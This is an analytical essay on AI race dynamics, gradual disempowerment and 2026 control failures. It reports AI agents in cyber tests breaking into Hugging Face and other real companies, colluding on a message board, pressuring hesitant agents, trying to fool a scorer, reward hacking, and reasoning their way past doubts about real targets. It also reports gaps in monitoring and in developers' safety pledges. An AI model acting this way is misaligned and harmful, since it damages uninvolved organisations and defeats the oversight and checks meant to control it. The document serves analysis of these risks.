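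### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research on AI without each improvement being larger than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback loop using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 12%, and that extra research improves AI by a further 6%. The elasticities are 1.2 and 0.5, and their product is 0.6. The 6% leads to another 3.6%, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last, for a total improvement of about 25%. If the product were greater than 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

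A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop from using AI to build better AI is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. They also say AI may be improving at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. METR's assessment can't rule this out because it relied heavily on well-specified tasks.

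A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that depends on whether feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. Progress can be fast for other reasons while the feedback is weak, and the feedback can pass the critical point before anyone sees an acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

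Earlier in the year there were good reasons to think the effect was small. In May, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to explain the jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. METR's later estimate doesn't refute Todd's argument, since AI's contribution grew during the year, but it does count against forecasts of slow change. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

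But even a weak loop gives a developer a strong reason to put a new model to work quickly. With a product of 0.6, a 10% improvement eventually grows to 25%. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is therefore a better argument against an imminent runaway than against the claim that the loop makes developers give up more by being cautious.

### Less time for safety work

If a new model used to take a year and research doubles in speed, the next one takes six months. A safety team working at its old speed can do only half as much work on each model. An outside study that takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, takes up 42% of the time between models instead of 21%. If the pace doubled again with each generation, the intervals would shrink to three months and then to six or seven weeks, when a new model would be ready before reviewers had finished an 11-week study of the last one.

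AI can speed up safety research too. If it doubles the speed of both safety research and model development, each model receives as much safety work as before. But some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, such as observing how a model behaves over months of use, and some depends on people reading and judging the results. The table shows an example where AI makes the rest of the safety work ten times as fast while models improve twice as fast as before.

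| Share of safety work that AI can't speed up | Speed of safety work overall | Safety work done per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times as fast | 5 times as much |
| A quarter | 3.1 times as fast | 54% more |
| Half | 1.8 times as fast | 9% less |
| Three quarters | 1.3 times as fast | 35% less |

In this example, safety work keeps up as long as AI can speed up at least 56% of it. But a tenfold gain may be optimistic, because safety researchers need chips for their experiments and their AI assistants. Hindustan Times reports that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. AI may also speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because it helps most with tasks that have clear answers. It is easier to check whether a model has solved a coding problem than whether it would behave well when nobody was watching.

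Researchers also need to trust the AI that helps them. In Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, models that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research. If people have to check everything an AI assistant does, the checking adds to the share of the work that AI can't speed up.

Even when AI does help with safety research, a developer in a race may use part of the safety gain to move faster, as the developers in Gan's model did. To keep the full benefit, a developer would have to hold its pace steady while its safety research improved. When a developer uses AI to build better AI, each large improvement in its models means it gives up more progress by holding that pace.

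## Can useful delegation add up to a loss of control without any single accident?

Organisations other than AI developers can also move faster by handing work to AI. A shop can let an agent order its stock, and a ministry can let one decide benefit claims. Each of these choices may be sensible, because the agent is cheaper, quicker and usually right. But once some organisations have delegated, those that keep people in charge may fall behind and feel forced to follow. If this continued long enough, people could become unable to take the important decisions back.

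This slow version of the argument does not need the third link in the chain, because no AI system has to exceed its authority if people keep giving it more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local delegations that are often rational. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone isn't enough. For example, a city that relies on AI to run its waterworks still has control if its engineers could take over tomorrow.

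### Do the AI systems have to be misaligned?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A police force can try thousands of ways to reduce the number of reported crimes and keep whichever ones work. Some will prevent crime, but others will only discourage people from reporting it. Machine learning makes this kind of search much more powerful, so Christiano expects companies and governments to get better at hitting targets that increasingly differ from what people want. People would notice the early cases and correct the targets, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated to make without AI. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so even well-informed observers might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

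Christiano's story can also end abruptly. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to get it. If society relied on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed together, these systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate, and a war or a cyberattack could set off a collapse. The end could also be quiet. Generals might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. Christiano's account assumes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want, and he presents these as the most important problems in that case.

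Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) focuses on competition between the companies that use AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. In his story, software first helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that use it outpace the rest and begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies run by people. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against it. By the time people realise that the web is using up the land, water and air they need, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

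Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they do the reverse. Banks fail to keep up in one version and automate themselves in another. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever removes the next delay caused by humans. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough to prevent this ending, just as a group walking to a restaurant will carry on if one person wanders off.

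His companies do have misaligned AI systems, in that training gave the systems their real goals and no one can read them. If every company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it would be less clear why the shareholders would let it ruin the air they breathe. One possible answer is that most of the damage from pollution falls on people other than the company's owners.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition could select for AI agents with bad goals. Companies will give their agents different instructions, copy the agents that do best and drop the others. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second may earn more and be copied more often. Over many generations, agents could become more deceptive and power-seeking even if nobody intended this. Some developers might build well-behaved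 systems, but Hendrycks expects less scrupulous developers to outcompete them.

But selection can favour obedience over selfishness, as it has in the dogs farmers have bred for thousands of years. Which AI traits spread depends on what buyers reward, though buyers may miss misconduct such as the falsified medical records in Li and colleagues' experiment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, because its argument applies even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials can refuse cruel orders. The paper compares a future state that lives off AI profits to today's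 oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. People could still vote, but their votes could matter less because the state would no longer depend on its citizens.

Trying to fix the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say over where society is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities.

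This may not always be a loss of control over AI. If an automated police force obeys a president, the president controls it, even if everyone else has little influence. The argument is strongest when decisions emerge from thousands of interacting systems, and each system obeys somebody but nobody can change the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out as a result. The estimate is a personal judgement, and none of these accounts contains a calculation to support it.

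### When does delegation become too costly to reverse?

A hypothetical company has sales of $100 million a year and a profit of $5 million. It first gives purchasing to an AI agent, which saves $2 million a year. A few buyers stay on to check large orders. If the agent does the job badly, the company can hire more buyers, perhaps including some of its former staff.

Next the company automates code review. Agents already write most of its software, and having other agents check it saves another $2 million. This step is harder to undo. The company could hire engineers to review new code, but nobody on its staff has read much of the code from the past two years, and the purchasing agent runs on that code.

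Finally, an AI system takes over budgeting. It divides the money among departments using figures from the purchasing agent, and recommends how much to spend on people who could check its work. The directors approve the totals. This saves another $2 million. To check a budget properly, the directors would now have to check the purchasing data and the software that produced it.

Meanwhile the company's rivals have made the same savings and cut their prices, so it has had to cut its own. It now saves $6 million a year, but its profit is still $5 million. After the first two steps, bringing the people back would have reduced that profit to $1 million. After the third, handing over budgeting, it would cause a loss of $1 million a year, not counting the cost of studying all the unread code. In this example, the third step makes reversal too costly, even though there has been no accident and the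 directors still have the legal right to change their minds.

That point could come sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If the resulting shortage made bringing people back 50% more expensive, undoing only the first two steps would already cost $6 million a year.

But the company is trapped only because its rivals also cut their staff and prices. If they hadn't, its profit would have risen to $11 million, and it could easily afford to reverse all three steps. A country may still be able to restore human budgeting by requiring it of every company, because they could then all raise their prices together.

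*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the idea to whole institutions. It proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost too much for too long for any institution to find it worthwhile. The paper leaves open where that threshold lies for any major system.

### What happens to human review when output doubles?

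*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on an early stage of this process. It studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a "2×" target in June 2025 for AI to double each engineer's output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. The company did not limit how much engineers could use AI tools. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis.

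The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 requests to 44.3. AI may not account for all of this increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

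Total requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more code than before, but much more code also went unreviewed by anyone. For every 100 earlier requests there were about 310 later ones. People reviewed 89 of the earlier requests and about 211 of the later ones, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra human review was approval without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers may read a request carefully before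 silently approving it, but with more requests to handle, they probably had less time to do so.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost reviews may never have caught much, in which case the company was right to drop them. Or the harm may take longer to appear, since these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The company's target counted the extra output but not the loss of human review. Christiano worries about this kind of gap between a measure and its purpose.

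This company could still restore its earlier level of human review, but that would be expensive. At its new volume, it would need 31% more human reviews to return to 89% coverage, and 86% more reviews with comments to return to 39%. The study can't show whether rivals would have taken its customers if it had done so, because it follows only one company, and the immediate pressure came from an executive's target. Some employers have pushed AI adoption harder. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools, according to He and colleagues.

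*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at openly published code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The heaviest users of AI agents already received less review than others in early 2024, before such agents were in use, but their rate later fell from about 50% to below 30%.

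People still seem to review some AI-written code carefully, but that review covers a smaller share of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code by humans. It also cites research showing that many AI-written changes receive no review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This evidence all comes from software, where every change leaves a record and automated tests can catch many mistakes. It is weak evidence of how closely people check an AI system's budgets or its decisions on benefit claims.

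### Could people still take the decisions back?

Even if AI did most of the work, people would still own the companies and make the laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute money to those who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to keep people in power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

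*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues more formally against relying on the law. It claims that legal rights protect people only while the share of resources they need is smaller than the value AI gets from depending on them plus what it would lose in a conflict. If dependence were worth 5% of all resources to the AI and avoiding conflict another 3%, people would be safe only while they needed less than 8%. This applies to AI that bargains for itself and would break the law if it gained by doing so. If AI systems obey their owners, the law has to restrain the owners, as it does today. People would then still be in control, though a few of them might hold far too much power.

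Good AI might also make delegation safer. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase our effective control over events. An aligned adviser could also warn its users when they were giving away too much control. But the directors in the example might be unable to afford to change their position alone, even if they understood it perfectly. The warning would help most if it led companies or voters to act together, which the adviser could also help them do.

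According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch could show that no single answer would do much harm and still miss this growth in influence. This may not matter if the system is honest, but a user who no longer checks its advice is unlikely to find out whether it is.

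Companies can also reverse automation that goes badly, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. This should work when failures are easy to see. But Hendrycks worries about systems that go for months or years without needing correction, leading managers to remove the people who check them. Suppose a purchasing agent makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 orders. Someone who checks 1,000 orders a year will find a mistake about once a decade, and a manager may well decide the job is a waste of money. If the company places a million orders a year, the agent will make about 1,000 serious mistakes in that decade. Customers or suppliers would notice some of them, so the danger is greatest where mistakes are hard to see.

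Adoption may be too slow for any of this to happen soon. In a review posted under Critch's essay, one reader objected that the companies in his scenario always make the most efficient change, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for years and may face a backlash from customers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress.

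Even in software, the figures are mixed. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI daily, but only 17% of the changes in the study of published code showed traceable AI use by the end of the study. At the company with the 2× target, where conditions for adoption were close to ideal, output took ten months to double. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in parts that dated from before 2022, a gain that could be due to chance. Organisations that depend on old systems may therefore benefit less from delegating and face less of a threat from rivals that delegate.

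A slow pace would give people time to make rules and keep their skills, but it would also make the change harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If both levelled off even as capable AI became cheap, the argument for a slow loss of control would look much weaker.

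## Did commercial pressure cause the control failures of 2026?

The four-link argument predicts accidents, although people could also lose control slowly without any. In several accidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission, and people later shut them out. These control failures can test the argument's second and third links. If the argument is right, the evidence should show that a developer weakened its precautions to gain time or money and that stronger precautions would have prevented the failure.

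### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computers. In this test, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret code, or flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, inside a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access.

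The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

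Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the right flag without breaking into anything, and they would have received full marks for submitting it. But their instructions said that only the intended method would count, and after reading the ExploitGym paper they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't have. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search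 for ready-made solutions.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

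Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended them, but couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before the break-in. In late May, during training, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software server to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

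On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. Staff investigated the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' passwords, blocked the route the agents had used and had a new server running within about six hours of opening a security investigation. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had got back onto the internet through a different flaw and set up new message boards.

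Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents set off an alarm by breaking into the company's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and almost eight weeks after the first sightings in May.

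### What OpenAI's investigation blames

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, refusal to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a habit of adopting other agents' goals. It traces some of this to training. One agent, for example, had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied the program and was rewarded for it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

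OpenAI also faults its own precautions. The safeguards it uses for customers' agents didn't cover these tests, and neither did the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company had concentrated those monitors on other work, especially coding by its own staff. It admits weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident.

METR's investigation can't confirm most of this, so the best evidence about why OpenAI's precautions failed comes from OpenAI. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mainly from 7 to 13 July. It did not examine how that behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses.

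### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 of its own security test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that these runs affected three organisations and that the earliest incident dated from April.

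All three incidents involved tests set up by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the machines were connected to the internet. Claude didn't have to escape from anything. Three different models then behaved in different ways:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address used the same name. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop.
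- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.

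Anthropic first judged these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It found that the models had engaged in motivated reasoning, reading the evidence in a way that let them continue, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

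In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Smaller failures seem to be common across the industry. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents from all the major AI companies misbehaved.

### Which causes are documented?

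The table separates what the companies and METR state from what other people can only infer.

| Possible cause | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Stated by OpenAI, with supporting evidence from METR | Stated by Anthropic, more clearly in August than in July |
| Weak containment | Stated by OpenAI: agents got out through unknown flaws in a shared server | Stated by Anthropic: internet access was open by mistake |
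| Safeguards switched off on purpose | Stated by OpenAI | Stated by Anthropic |
| Too little monitoring | Stated by OpenAI: its monitors didn't cover these tests | Stated by Anthropic: it mostly checked samples afterwards |
| Mishandled warnings | Stated by OpenAI | None reported |
| Tasks with no proper solution | Stated by OpenAI and METR | Partly stated: two incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its target |
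| Haste | Inferred from the dates | Stated for the building of training tasks, but only inferred for the security tests |
| Thin staffing | No published evidence | Inferred from a backlog of flagged training tasks |

The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, drew harsher conclusions about the monitoring in a letter to Anthropic. It pointed out that the earliest breach went undetected for about three months, and added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair inference, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

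### Would stronger precautions have worked?

The evidence for the third link is good. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

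Both results come from OpenAI, and the first probably overstates how well the monitors work, because the company improved them using what it had learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, correctly identified the cause and let the run continue.

Anthropic's case is simpler. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have exposed the mistake before a false belief harmed any model or led one to do harm. Checking the records would have exposed it soon afterwards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

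A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is has to test it without the filters that hide its abilities, so a missing safeguard isn't always a precaution that somebody skipped. But this doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a model can be monitored without making it less capable, or why OpenAI let so many agents share a server and a password.

The number of tests also mattered. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing a breach. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs used the same scenario. Precautions that are enough for a thousand runs can therefore fail over a hundred thousand, even with the same model. At OpenAI, scale also mattered because agents that found the message board could build on each other's discoveries.

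### The case that growth outran security

So the precautions were too weak, and stronger ones would probably have helped. The reason they were weak is less clear. One possible explanation is that the companies were increasing their models' capabilities, and how much they ran them, faster than they were strengthening security.

Anthropic comes close to saying this about itself. By spring 2026, it was building training tasks faster than its systems could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each task that the automatic checks flagged, and faulty tasks began to appear faster than the company could remove or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Some faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.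 Anthropic's security team had also concluded by early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The work that followed strengthened many systems but, as Anthropic admits, overlooked tests, especially those run by outside contractors.

These faulty tasks may have made the models more dangerous. To test this, Anthropic took 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on, and trained a large model on them. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training didn't behave nearly as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

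These faulty tasks came from a company's real training, unlike the deliberately broken ones in Jose and Stastny's experiment. But Anthropic gave the model a concentrated set of them. The company suspects that the faulty tasks it missed contributed to its three breaches, but calls this a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, the incidents fit the argument quite well. Anthropic built training tasks faster than it could check them, some of those tasks rewarded cheating, and models trained on them broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic doesn't say why it built tasks so quickly, but it is hard to think of a reason other than wanting better models sooner.

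OpenAI's statements are less direct. It says that the huge scale of its training runs, unstable equipment and small setup errors make it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution. It trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it describes persistence as crucial for solving complex tasks. Customers would also want both qualities in an agent that works unsupervised for days. In the tests, these qualities kept agents working on impossible tasks and led them to help each other cheat.

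The timing also suggests commercial pressure. OpenAI restarted the tests about two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server at one of the world's leading AI companies. With more time, it might have found the message from the team that had seen the same behaviour in May, if there was one. OpenAI hasn't explained why it restarted so soon.

### The case that these were engineering errors

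The other reading is that the incidents were mistakes in safety work, not shortcuts taken to release a product sooner. The purpose of ExploitGym was to find out how dangerous the models were. A company that cared only about speed could have run fewer such tests, or none, and avoided these accidents.

No launch seems to have depended on the results. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model and only a few of its staff used it. In July, however, the company had called it a "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, since "pre-release" can mean unreleased. METR didn't investigate whether the research model would have contributed to products in other ways, such as by generating training data.

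The kinds of errors behind these failures also occur in organizations without competitors, such as public hospitals and government departments. Two companies each misunderstood what the other had set up. People on call treated an alarm as a nuisance caused by a test. The staff who saw the first signs and the leaders who later needed to know about them understood the situation differently. Several of the missing precautions would also have taken very little time or money, such as verifying an internet connection or telling the model plainly which systems were off limits. A wish to save money or win a race therefore doesn't easily explain why nobody took them.

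The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell, had a similar accident. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its security tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident is a useful comparison because the testers had a control failure even though they had no commercial reason to hurry.

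But the institute was testing a model that Anthropic had trained. If rushed training had made Mythos 5 reckless, the model would behave recklessly no matter who ran the test. The comparison weakens the claim that commercial pressure made testing careless, but commercial pressure could still have caused misalignment in training.

The second reading also relies on a narrow idea of commercial pressure, which can have an effect even without a launch date. If a company has more security work than its staff can do, they will give priority to whatever looks most dangerous, and an internal test with fictional targets looks safe. Anthropic itself says that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. Staff can miss quick checks because they are busy with longer ones. But this happens in every organisation with a limited budget, so a missed check alone doesn't show that the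 pursuit of profit was responsible.

The first reading is currently stronger for training, because Anthropic says it built tasks faster than it could check them. The second reading is at least as strong for the tests. Neither company has said that it knowingly accepted weaker security to move faster. Establishing the second link would require evidence of a decision like that, or of a budget that made weak security inevitable.

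### What would settle it

Three kinds of record would help most. The first is schedules. If OpenAI's researchers needed the ExploitGym results by a certain date in July, and managers cited that date when they restarted the tests, the incident would be strong evidence for the second link. If there was no deadline and staff restarted the tests because they thought they had fixed the problem, it would be evidence of poor judgement.

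Three figures would show whether security had kept up: the number of security staff per thousand agents over the past two years, the number of flagged training tasks per reviewer, and the share of computing power used for monitoring. OpenAI says it is now using significantly more computing power for monitors that read the models' reasoning. If it refused a request for that computing power before July because research or customers needed it, then it put speed ahead of precautions, as the argument predicts.

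Internal warnings matter most for judging intent. The team that saw agents on the internet in May must have told somebody or decided not to. If someone emailed to ask for a halt and was refused, that would support the first reading, and so would a pattern of staff keeping quiet because they expected a refusal. A report that went unread because it was sent to the wrong department would support the second.

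OpenAI has published the dates of several warnings and a summary of how staff responded, but not the warnings themselves. Anthropic has described its backlog of faulty tasks, but has not said how large it was or how many people worked on it. Neither company has released schedules or staffing figures for the tests. None of the seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on for the outside investigation concerned deadlines, budgets or staff, so we can't infer from METR's silence about haste whether there was any.

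The companies' silence isn't very informative either, since both have reasons to avoid the subject. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A company in that position would be unwise to volunteer that it had rushed. But a subpoena can also obtain emails and schedules that a voluntary report leaves out. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones, including how the agents' motives arose from the way developers trained and used them. Those researchers could trace a faulty training task to the person who approved it and find out how many other tasks that person had to check the same day.

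## What have developers done when safety cost them money or time?

Developers have weakened several of their safety promises since 2023, but in 2026 they also held back a model for months and stopped some training for weeks while rivals were close behind. Policy changes and delays like these show more about whether developers chose speed over safety than most accidents do, because somebody had to decide on them and usually gave a reason.

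### Promises with a way out

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. The newsletter Memorandum calls this pledge central to Anthropic's claim that safety commitments can survive commercial pressure.

Anthropic then loosened its policy in steps. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the October 2024 version replaced numerical limits with vaguer ones. In response, SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. It lowered the score again, to 1.7, a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the original pledge and replaced it with regular risk reports and safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

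Anthropic still has a narrower commitment, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But leads in this industry are short. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that even freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A pause that ended when the lead did would probably be short too, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was significant.

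The same policy contains an argument that may explain the change. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic wrote that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible to achieve unless the whole industry acts together. One company does achieve much less by slowing down alone, at least in Gan's model. But a developer can test its own model for longer without anybody's help, and the exit also applies to that kind of delay.

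In April 2025, OpenAI had added a different exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions make the clause less alarming, but if every developer had one, the least careful of them could give all the others a reason to relax their requirements.

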